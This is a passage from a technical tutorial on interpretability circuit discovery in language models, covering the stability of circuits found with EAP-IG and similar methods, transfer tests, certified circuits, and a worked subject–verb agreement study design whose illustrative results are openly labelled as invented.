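Méloux and colleagues then searched for whole circuits with EAP-IG in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They used the indirect object and greater-than tasks, as well as subject–verb agreement, in which the model must choose a singular or plural verb. The table shows the average overlap between circuits. The last column covers only the five combinations of model and task for which they report all three tests.

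| Change to the prompts | Overlap, all combinations | Overlap, same five combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| New data of the same kind | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.80 |

They tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one of the eight combinations they tested this way, GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, met that minimum.

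The low bootstrap figures are odd, because bootstrap samples should vary about as much as new samples of the same size. The bootstrap circuits were also much less accurate. For Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect object task, they disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new data. The two experiments probably differed in something besides the sampling, such as the number of prompts. Some of the instability may also come from failed searches.

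Seth and colleagues report much higher stability for CircuitKIT, with overlaps of 0.80–0.92 across three random seeds in 12 combinations of model and task. But they selected whole heads and MLP layers, which are far fewer than edges, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

Better estimates of edge effects can also reduce sampling error. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out a flaw in EAP-IG, which multiplies an edge's average gradient by the total change in its activation. Suppose the gradient is 4 in the first half of the path from the corrupted input to the clean one and 0 in the second half, and the activation rises by 1, all in the second half. The rise has no effect on the output, but EAP-IG still scores the edge (4 + 0)/2 × 1 = 2. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in activation at that step, which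 gives 4 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. When each method was run on separate samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did and were about equally faithful.

### Does rewording change the circuit?

Wu and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues for the claim that paraphrasing can change a circuit dramatically. The averages in the table don't support this, since paraphrases gave the highest overlap.

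Their own experiment gives stronger evidence. They took 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in several templates and found a circuit for each prompt separately in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups.

The two studies may disagree because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement task. They also averaged over many prompts to find each circuit, which can hide differences between templates.

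Wu and colleagues conclude that different templates activate different circuits, and that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible to find because nobody can test every template. But the Jaccard index compares only which edges two circuits contain, so it can be low even when the circuits do the same thing.

### Changing the method

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied the search. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, they found one greater-than circuit with 28 edges and another with 10 by changing how they averaged the scores and which replacement activations they used. The circuits had three edges in common, an overlap of 0.086. Yet they disagreed with the full model at similar rates, on 19% and 20% of prompts.

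On the indirect object task, two variants of the search found circuits with six and nine edges. They shared one edge, an overlap of 0.071. Both circuits were small, and the output of each differed from the model's on 69% of prompts, so we can't conclude much from their low overlap about whether good circuits are stable.

However, the variation between methods is limited. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 greater-than circuits from GPT-2 small, varying the sampling and several parts of the method. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of the circuits, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits.

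The strength of the corruption matters as well as its type. Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the input embeddings at nine strengths between 0.01 and 5. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at a strength of about 0.2. A circuit found at one noise strength may therefore differ from one found at another.

Even a well-studied circuit can depend on the search method. For the indirect object task, Seth and colleagues found that methods based on edge attribution patching recovered the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. Another method, CD-T, gave an equally faithful circuit that contained none of those heads.

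### Different circuits, same behaviour

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Bayat Makou and colleagues, tests whether circuits with different edges implement different mechanisms. The prompts contain a repeated sequence such as A B C D … A B C, which the model should continue with D. In four conditions, the words came from a single band of frequency in the models' training data, with lengths matched across bands. A fifth, the control, mixed words from all four bands. For each condition, the team drew three separate datasets and ran ACDC on each in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

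In the largest model, circuits from different bands overlapped by only 0.366, but two circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.385. Nearly all of the difference between bands would therefore have appeared with a new sample from the same band. With only one circuit per band, a researcher could mistake this sampling variation for a difference in how the model copies rare and common words. The gap between same-band and different-band overlap was statistically reliable in all five models but never larger than 0.032.

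The circuits also worked on each other's prompts. In the largest model, they correctly completed 88% of sequences from their own band and 86% from the others. The difference was only 2–3 percentage points in every model.

The scores behind these averages depend on the direction of transfer. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on common ones, but circuits found with common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, because rarer words gave larger circuits that contained most of the edges in the smaller ones. On a subject–verb agreement task, circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

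For a finer test, they started with the core of edges that appeared in all five conditions. They added the other edges from one band's circuit and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the circuit's own condition}}$$

In the largest model, the gains were 0.733 and 0.756, a ratio of 97%. The lowest ratio was 81%, in the smallest model. The test probably included every edge outside the core, although the paper describes the added edges as specific to one band. The gains equal the whole difference between the core and the full circuits, and in a separate analysis, edges from only one condition added almost nothing. Many of the edges outside the core also appear in other bands' circuits, which makes the high transfer less surprising.

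In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the difference between the core and full circuits. This suggests repeating noisy searches and keeping the edges that most of them select.

### Could the test have detected two mechanisms?

A transfer test is useful only if it can fail, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also tried theirs on models with two known mechanisms. They trained small transformers on a task in which the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or use a memorized table. In six models, removing attention heads damaged only the copying, and removing MLPs damaged only the memorized answers.

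| Comparison | Overlap | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule, different samples | 0.789 | 99.9% of accuracy |
| Different rules | 0.211 | −5.6% transfer efficiency |

Circuits of these sizes would have an overlap of 0.141 by chance. The edges specific to one rule did not help on the other, so the test can detect separate mechanisms when they use separate components. It might still miss mechanisms that share most of their components, as mechanisms in a real language model may.

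It can also miss small differences. The main experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a same-band advantage of 1.3–2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones. It found advantages of 1.6–2.9 points in all five models. These were no longer significant when the researchers replaced activations with averages, and they nearly disappeared when the researchers used zeros, though zeros also reduced the accuracy of the larger circuits almost to chance. The results therefore support a largely shared mechanism but don't rule out a small specialized part.

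Another test copied the residual stream at the final token from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time. These results come from the layer where copying worked best, which was usually near the end of the model. By then the activation may contain little more than the chosen answer, so the test doesn't show that the model computed the answer the same way in both bands.

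### Keeping components or keeping edges

Transfer can also look better than it is if the test keeps more than the circuit. Suppose a circuit contains one edge from head A to head C, but A also sends its output to ten other components. An edge-level test keeps only the edge to C, while a source-level test also keeps the ten connections that the search rejected.

In the largest Pythia model, the core's accuracy was about 12% with the selected edges alone and about 97% with all the outgoing connections, a gap of 85 percentage points. The gap was 22 points in the smallest model. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore recommend edge-level tests for comparing circuits. A source-level score is still meaningful for claims about whole heads, but it can't show that a particular set of edges is sufficient.

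### Transfer tests for prompt pairs

Suppose a researcher corrects a confound, repeats the search and gets a circuit that overlaps with the old one by 0.60. If two samples of the original pairs also give circuits with an overlap of 0.60, the correction may have made no difference, and the result doesn't show that the confound had distorted the first circuit.

A reasonable test is to find circuits on two samples of the old pairs and two of the new ones, then compare the overlap within each design with the overlap between them. The researcher should also test each circuit on held-out pairs from the other design. If a circuit does well on its own pairs and worse on the others by more than the noise, that is better evidence that the designs capture different things. Rai and colleagues estimated a median noise floor of 5.6 percentage points of faithfulness with 200 test prompts per task variant.

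Successful transfer doesn't prove there is only one mechanism. A large circuit may contain two mechanisms, and Franco and colleagues found that the same heads can carry different signals on different prompts.

### Choosing between two circuits

If two samples give different circuits, one option is to keep the one with the higher faithfulness. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They compared circuits of equal size and scored each one on 100 prompts by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. They then used 100 new prompts to check how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, on the greater-than task, any valid answer.

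On four tasks in pretrained models, the circuit with the higher faithfulness did worse on the new prompts in 13–24% of comparisons, depending on the search method. In those comparisons, the gap was mostly small, averaging 0.9–2.0 percentage points, or one or two prompts in 100. Some of these reversals could be due to chance. The two measures also needn't agree exactly, because a small change in probability can change the top answer.

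The problem was worse when the faithfulness test replaced activity outside the circuit with zeros. For circuits from Edge-SP, a method that learns which edges to keep, choosing by faithfulness then meant picking the worse circuit in 43% of comparisons, with an average loss of 11.8 points.

Geng and colleagues suggest that the test partly causes the reversals. Replacing activity outside the circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, and this may affect one circuit more than another. They selected 100 reversals and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 cases, the better circuit then scored higher on faithfulness. They tried up to 50 combinations of signals per case, which made success easier, but they counted a combination only if it also worked on new prompts.

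The same study shows that repeated searches can produce many different circuits that work well. Thirty runs of EAP-IG on the indirect object task, each with 100 prompts, produced 30 different circuits of 963 edges. On average, these circuits matched the model's answer on 98% of new prompts.

### Guaranteeing stability

A researcher can keep only the components that most searches select, instead of choosing one circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use this idea to provide a guarantee in *Certified Circuits*. They create 1,000 random subsets of a dataset by deleting each example with probability $p$, and run the search on every subset. A component enters the circuit only if the search selects it in more than a share τ of the subsets, such as 95%.

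The guarantee depends on how often the deletions remove the examples that someone might change. If $r$ examples change, all of them are missing from a subset with probability $p^r$, and the change can't affect that subset. A component's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most $1 - p^r$. It keeps at least half the votes as long as τ − (1 − $p^r$) ≥ 0.5, which gives the largest number of changes the guarantee covers:

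$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With $p$ = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, which rounds down to one added, removed or replaced example. Anani and colleagues extend the guarantee to 59 changes with larger datasets, but only by deleting about 99% of the examples each time. The votes come from a finite number of subsets, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

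In GPT-2 small, ordinary EAP-IG needed 30% of the edges to reach 100% accuracy on the indirect object task, while the certified circuit needed 13%. On the greater-than task, the figures were 4% and 1%. Anani and colleagues tuned $p$ and τ for each language task and reported the best setting, which may exaggerate the certified circuits' advantage.

They also applied the method to an image classifier. The neurons it dropped from the circuit for digital watches responded mostly to things that often appear with watches, such as hands and wrists. Hands appear in only some pictures of watches, so the search selected these neurons on some subsets and not others.

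### A confound in every pair

A confound present in every pair is also present in every subset. In the earlier example with two imaginary heads, head B favours whichever name comes first. If the researcher swaps the names throughout the sentence and always lists the answer first, B's patching effect is −2 in every pair, so its average is −2 in every bootstrap sample. If the cut-off is an effect of 1 in either direction, B gets 100% of the votes and enters the certified circuit.

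The guarantee doesn't help because it covers too few changes. Counterbalancing the order of the names in 300 such pairs would change 150 of them, but even a guarantee for 59 changes covers only datasets in which at least 241 pairs still have the confound.

A confound in a minority of pairs can look stable too. If B had an effect of −2 in 60 of the 300 pairs and 0 in the rest, its average would be −0.4 with a standard error of only 0.05.

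The worse dataset can even produce more stable circuits. Adding templates and counterbalancing the name order makes effects vary more from pair to pair, so circuits from the improved dataset may overlap less than circuits from a single confounded template. To detect the confound, the researcher has to change the edit as well as the sample. If the edit changes only the repeated name, B's effect is 0 in every pair.

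## What does a complete design look like for one behaviour?

English verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in "The boy near the teacher has" and "The boys near the teacher have". This pair, from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), suits a worked example because the answer is one token and adding one letter to the subject changes it. The study below is a proposal, and its results are invented except where a source is named.

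### Rival cues

A model could choose the right verb, or be pushed towards the wrong one, by using something other than the subject's number:

- Number of the nearest noun. People who hear "the key to the cabinets" sometimes continue with "are", an error that *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) calls agreement attraction. Language models make it too. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found that Pythia-1b got both sentences right in 94.8% of pairs. Its errors came when the nearest noun and the subject differed in number.
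- A final "-s". Yao and colleagues tested their circuit on new nouns and on sentences from Wikipedia, but every plural subject they list for these tests ends in "-s". A circuit that detects the letter could have passed them all.
- Noun frequency. Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted nouns into frequency bands and found that a plural is typically about one band below its singular, or roughly 3.5 times rarer.
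- Sentence length. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, compares "Alice" with "Alice and Bob", which changes the number but also adds two words.

### The eight sentences

Crossing the subject's number, the nearest noun's number and the type of plural gives eight sentences:

| Subject's plural | Nearest noun | Singular subject | Plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|
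| Regular | Singular | The boy near the teacher has | The boys near the teacher have |
| Regular | Plural | The boy near the teachers has | The boys near the teachers have |
| Irregular | Singular | The child near the teacher has | The children near the teacher have |
| Irregular | Plural | The child near the teachers has | The children near the teachers have |

Each row is a contrast pair in which only the subject changes. The irregular rows change the subject's number without adding an "-s".

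Using both singular and plural for the nearest noun also helps separate the effect of the subject's number from the effect of a mismatch between the nouns. In the agreement prompts that Bayat Makou and colleagues used, the two nouns always differ in number, as in "The curtains near the scaffold". The corrupted prompt changes only the subject, so its nouns always match. A component that detects a mismatch would therefore respond to the original prompt but not the corrupted one in every pair. In the crossed design, the edit creates a mismatch in half the pairs and removes one in the other half.

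*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) changes the subject pronoun instead. English pronouns don't form plurals with "-s", but there are too few to test whether a result holds for new words.

### State the estimand

The study asks how much each attention head in Pythia-1b helps carry the subject's number to the verb. For head $j$, the estimand is the average effect of replacing its output at the last token of a singular-subject prompt with its output from the plural-subject partner. The four kinds of pair get equal weight:

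$$\tau_j = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{r}\sum_{n} \bar{S}_j(r,n)$$

Here $r$ is the type of plural, $n$ is the grammatical number of the nearest noun, and $\bar{S}_j$ is the head's average patching effect for that kind of pair. Suppose one head's averages are −2.1 and −1.5 in the regular rows and −1.9 and −1.3 in the irregular ones. Its overall effect, weighting the four equally, is −1.7. Irregular nouns make up much less than half of the nouns in ordinary English, so a paper should give all four averages and let readers apply other weights.

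The result applies to short sentences with "near", not to agreement in general. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) swapped the subject's number in several sentence structures and found no consistent pattern in the heads' effects across them.

### Build the pairs and check their balance

Combining each of the eight regular and eight irregular subjects with 12 nearest nouns, in both singular and plural form, gives 16 × 12 × 2 = 384 pairs, 96 of each kind.

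Every noun should be a single token in both forms. Regular nouns are easy to find. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with 3,060 common nouns in Pythia's vocabulary and found 848 with single-token plurals. Software that labels parts of speech accepted both forms of 699, although three of those were mislabelled. Irregular nouns that don't end in "-s" are scarce, and many, such as "man", "woman" and "child", are very common, so the regular nouns should be about as common. Singulars are usually more common than plurals. To offset this, the set should also include nouns such as "parent", whose plural is more common.

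It is better to keep the pairs that the model gets wrong. If most errors occur when the two nouns differ in number, dropping the incorrect pairs would undo the crossing. The researcher can report results for the correctly answered pairs separately.

A short balance table might look like this:

| Feature | Singular subject | Plural subject | Within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 5 | 5 | Equal in all 384 |
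| Nearest noun is plural | 50% | 50% | Same in all 384 |
| Subject ends in "-s" | 0% | 50% | Changes in 192 |
| Subject's log frequency | 1.62 | 1.50 | Largest gap 0.5 |

The ending is still unbalanced, but only in the regular pairs, so comparing them with the irregular pairs shows how much the ending matters. The frequency gap of 0.12 on a base-10 log scale means the singulars are about 1.3 times as common as the plurals.

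### Choose placebo edits

Four placebo edits leave the subject singular and the correct verb unchanged. Each tests a different explanation:

- "boy" to "girl" tests the response to any new subject.
- "boy" to "boss" adds a final "-s" without making the noun plural.
- "boy" to a singular noun a tenth as common tests rarity.
- "teacher" to "teachers" changes the nearest noun's number.

The next table shows what happens with three imaginary heads that each follow one cue. The output measure is the logit of "has" minus the logit of "have", and every edit starts from a sentence with two singular nouns.

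| Edit | Subject-number head | Nearest-noun head | "-s" head |
|---|---|---|---|
| boy → boys | −2.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| child → children | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| boy → boss | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| teacher → teachers | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| boy → boys and teacher → teachers | −2.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 |

A researcher who made the whole sentence plural would see only the last row, and all three heads would seem to help with agreement. The separate edits show that the nearest-noun head does not respond to the subject and pushes the model towards the wrong verb whenever the two nouns differ in number.

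Real heads may mix these roles. If a head has an effect of −1.5 for the subject and −0.5 for the nearest noun, the paper should report both figures instead of giving the head a single label.

When the nearest noun is already plural, the last placebo edit makes it singular, and the effect changes sign. The researcher should reverse the sign of the effect in those cases before averaging, or the nearest-noun head's effect will average to zero.

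Yao and colleagues found that head 7 in layer 13 carries most of the agreement signal in Pythia-1b. They also patched the head's input from one word at a time. The effect was 0.380 for the subject, 0.184 for the preposition and only 0.016 for the nearest noun. This shows where the head gets the subject's number, but not whether the nearest noun's number affects the head, because that noun was the same in both prompts. The "teacher" to "teachers" edit would test this directly.

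Attention patterns alone don't show how much a head influences the model's behaviour. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads in GPT-2 small that attend from verbs to their subjects. They forced these heads to attend only to a different noun, then scored whether the model's next word suited the subject (1) or the other noun (0). The score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the original subject as the subject. The effect was significantly larger than for random heads on only one of two measures.

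### Fix the measure and the analysis

The researcher should choose the output measure before patching anything. "Has" minus "have" works for the main analysis, and "is" minus "are" can serve as a check. When measuring accuracy, the researcher should count a pair as correct only if the model gets both sentences right. A model that always preferred "has" would get half the sentences right but none of the pairs. The Pythia models that Yao and colleagues studied did prefer singular verbs early in training, regardless of the subject.

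The written plan should also include:

- the main comparison, here the effect of "boy" to "boys" minus the effect of "boy" to "girl"
- the correction for testing 128 heads
- the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.2 logits
- the replacement activations for the faithfulness test, since Seth and colleagues warn that changing them can reverse the ranking of discovery methods

Pairs that share a subject noun aren't independent, so if the researcher corrects for multiple tests with random sign changes, those pairs should all change sign together. Eight nouns allow only 256 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008. Adding more regular nouns would allow a more precise test.

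### Run the search and test it on held-out cells

The search uses only the 192 regular pairs. Earlier work suggests it will find few important heads. In Gemma 2B, for example, *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) found a head that writes the subject's number along a single direction. The researcher repeats the search on new samples and keeps the heads that most searches select.

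The irregular pairs then test whether the circuit relies on the final "-s". Suppose the plan allowed faithfulness to drop by up to 0.10, and the circuit's faithfulness is 0.86 on new regular pairs and 0.82 on irregular ones. The circuit passes because the drop is only 0.04. If it had relied on the final "-s", its faithfulness on the irregular pairs would have been close to zero.

New sentence types can reveal other limits. Yao and colleagues reduced their circuit to 18 neurons and one head. They then replaced the circuit's activations with those from the partner sentence, and measured how far this moved the model towards the partner's verb:

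| Test sentences | Share of the full change |
|---|---|
| Original type, such as "The guard near the doctors" | 83% |
| New subjects | 82% |
| New verbs | 85% |
| Relative clauses | 80–89% |
| Wikipedia sentences | 82% |
| Adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often" | 42% |

New words alone wouldn't have exposed the failure with adverbs. Yao and colleagues suggest that the last part of the circuit may work only when the verb directly follows a noun phrase.

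New words can also make a test harder to interpret. Marks and colleagues found that components in early layers often process particular words, so they left the first third of each circuit out of their faithfulness test. Their test therefore gives little evidence about that part.

### Calculate one sensitivity figure

The plurals' lower frequency could explain some of the head's average effect of −1.7. For frequency to explain the whole effect, making a noun ten times rarer would have to change the logit difference by 1.7 / 0.12, or about 14. If the placebo edit with a noun ten times rarer changes it by 0.3, frequency accounts for 0.3 × 0.12, or about 0.04, of the 1.7.

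The head's average effect is −1.8 for regular nouns and −1.6 for irregular ones, so the "-s" ending seems to add at most about 0.2 to the size of the effect in the regular pairs, unless another difference between the two sets of nouns hides part of the ending's contribution.

### Count the forward passes

Pythia-1b has 128 heads. Each pair needs two ordinary runs, 128 noising runs and 128 denoising runs, or 258 in total. Each of the four placebo edits needs one ordinary run and 128 patched runs, which adds 516. That makes 774 runs per pair, or about 297,000 for all 384 pairs.

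Yao and colleagues took one to two seconds on one GPU to evaluate a component on a test set, which usually had 192 pairs. At that speed, the whole experiment would take roughly half an hour to an hour.

Testing edges takes more compute. The model has about 10,000 of them, so noising every edge on every pair would take 3.8 million runs. A gradient method with ten steps would need only about 4,600 forward passes and 3,800 backward passes, but its scores are estimates. Repeated searches on several models can take far more compute than one experiment. Bayat Makou and colleagues used about 736 GPU-hours to choose thresholds and find 75 circuits for their copying task.

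### When no small edit exists

Refusal is harder to study this way. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a neighbour?" differ by one word, and a model should refuse only the second. But the edit also changes the topic from computing to people, and whether a request is harmful depends largely on what it is about.

| Step | What changes for refusal |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Still works, if the researcher specifies the kinds of request |
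| Pairs | Weaker, because similar requests replace one-word edits |
| Balance table | Still works, but will probably show large differences in vocabulary |
| Placebo edits | Still work, for example paraphrasing a harmful request or adding alarming words to a harmless one |
| Output measure | Weaker, because a refusal can begin in many ways |
| Patching by position | Weaker, because the words in the two requests don't line up |
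| Held-out test | Still works, and should leave out whole topics |
| Sensitivity figure | Weaker, because no edit changes the topic alone |

The researcher can still vary some features, such as alarming verbs, politeness and question format, independently of harmfulness. This would improve on the pairs used for the refusal circuit in CircuitKIT, which matched harmful and harmless requests mainly on length.

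Another option is to use one of the two search methods in CircuitKIT that need no corrupted prompts. IBCircuit learns which components it can mask while preserving the model's performance, and CD-T tracks how much each component contributes to the output. But without a contrast, the circuit may include everything the model needs to read any request and write a reply.

### Removing spurious features after the search

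Marks and colleagues developed a repair for data that nobody can match. It uses sparse autoencoders, which write an activation $x$ as a sum of features and a remainder:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Each feature has a direction $v_i$ and a strength $f_i(x)$. The constant $b$ is the same for every input, and $\epsilon(x)$ is what the features don't capture. Marks and colleagues treat the features and the error terms as components, estimate their patching effects from gradients, and keep the components whose effects are above a threshold. These form a sparse feature circuit, whose parts are often easier to interpret than attention heads or neurons.

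Marks and colleagues first tried this on subject-verb agreement. About 100 features and error terms explained most of the behaviour of Pythia-70M, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. For Gemma-2-2B, the figures were about 500 and 50,000. The comparison overstates the features' advantage, because one error term can hold much more information than one neuron. The circuits they interpreted in detail were much less complete, with a faithfulness of 0.21.

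They then used feature circuits to repair a classifier, with a method called SHIFT. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. Matching on gender was therefore impossible. SHIFT has four steps:

1. Find the features that the classifier relies on. There are no pairs, so the method estimates the effect of setting each feature to zero.
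2. Have a person inspect each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier's final layer on the same biased data.

Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 features in Pythia-70M irrelevant, and 43 of the 46 in Gemma-2-2B. They tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender instead of their profession, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

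| Classifier | Profession, Pythia | Profession, Gemma | Gender, Pythia | Gender, Gemma | Worst group, Pythia | Worst group, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 61.9% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 67.3% | 87.5% | 82.3% | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Same, then retrained | 93.1% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
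| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

With retraining, SHIFT did almost as well as training on balanced data, without using any balanced labels. Removing random features had no effect, so the choice of features mattered.

That choice depends on human judgement. Marks and colleagues looked at the texts that activated each feature most and at the words it made more likely. As a check, they used the balanced labels to select the same number of features automatically. Before retraining, the automatic selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 62.9% for Pythia and 56.7% for Gemma, so the human choices did better on one model and worse on the other. They couldn't use SHIFT with neurons because almost none were interpretable. They also acknowledge that different people might label the same feature differently.

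Gender is also an unusually easy case, since it shouldn't decide whether someone is a professor. With refusal, a feature that responds to weapons could be a topic confound or part of how the model detects harm. Even for agreement, a feature's top examples might all be plural nouns ending in "-s", which would leave unclear whether the feature detects plural number or the letter. The crossed design can distinguish the two because it includes irregular nouns, whose plurals don't end in "-s".

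SHIFT is therefore most useful when matching is impossible and people can easily agree on what is irrelevant. If researchers use it on a circuit, they should have at least two people judge the features without seeing their effect sizes, and report how often the judges agreed.

### A reporting checklist

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Question | The behaviour, the model and the target variable |
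| Estimand | The population of prompts, the weight of each kind and the direction of patching |
| Rival cues | Every nuisance feature considered, and whether the design fixes it, balances it or leaves it alone |
| Pairs | One example of each kind, and everything the edit changes |
| Filters | How many prompts each filter removed from each cell |
| Balance | Differences between the two sides and within pairs, including the largest |
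| Placebo edits | The cue that each edit tests, with separate results |
| Output measure | The exact formula, the answer tokens and the replacement activations |
| Analysis plan | What the researchers fixed before patching, and what they changed later |
| Statistics | The number of tests, the correction and which pairs count as independent |
| Search | The method, the cut-off, and whether scores kept their signs when averaged |
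| Stability | Overlap and transfer between circuits from repeated searches |
| Held-out tests | Faithfulness in each cell, including the worst, and whether the test kept whole components or only selected edges |
| Sensitivity | How strong a rival cue would have to be, and its measured strength if known |
| Human judgement | Who labelled the components, what they saw and how often they agreed |
| Materials | The prompts, code, random seeds and computing time |
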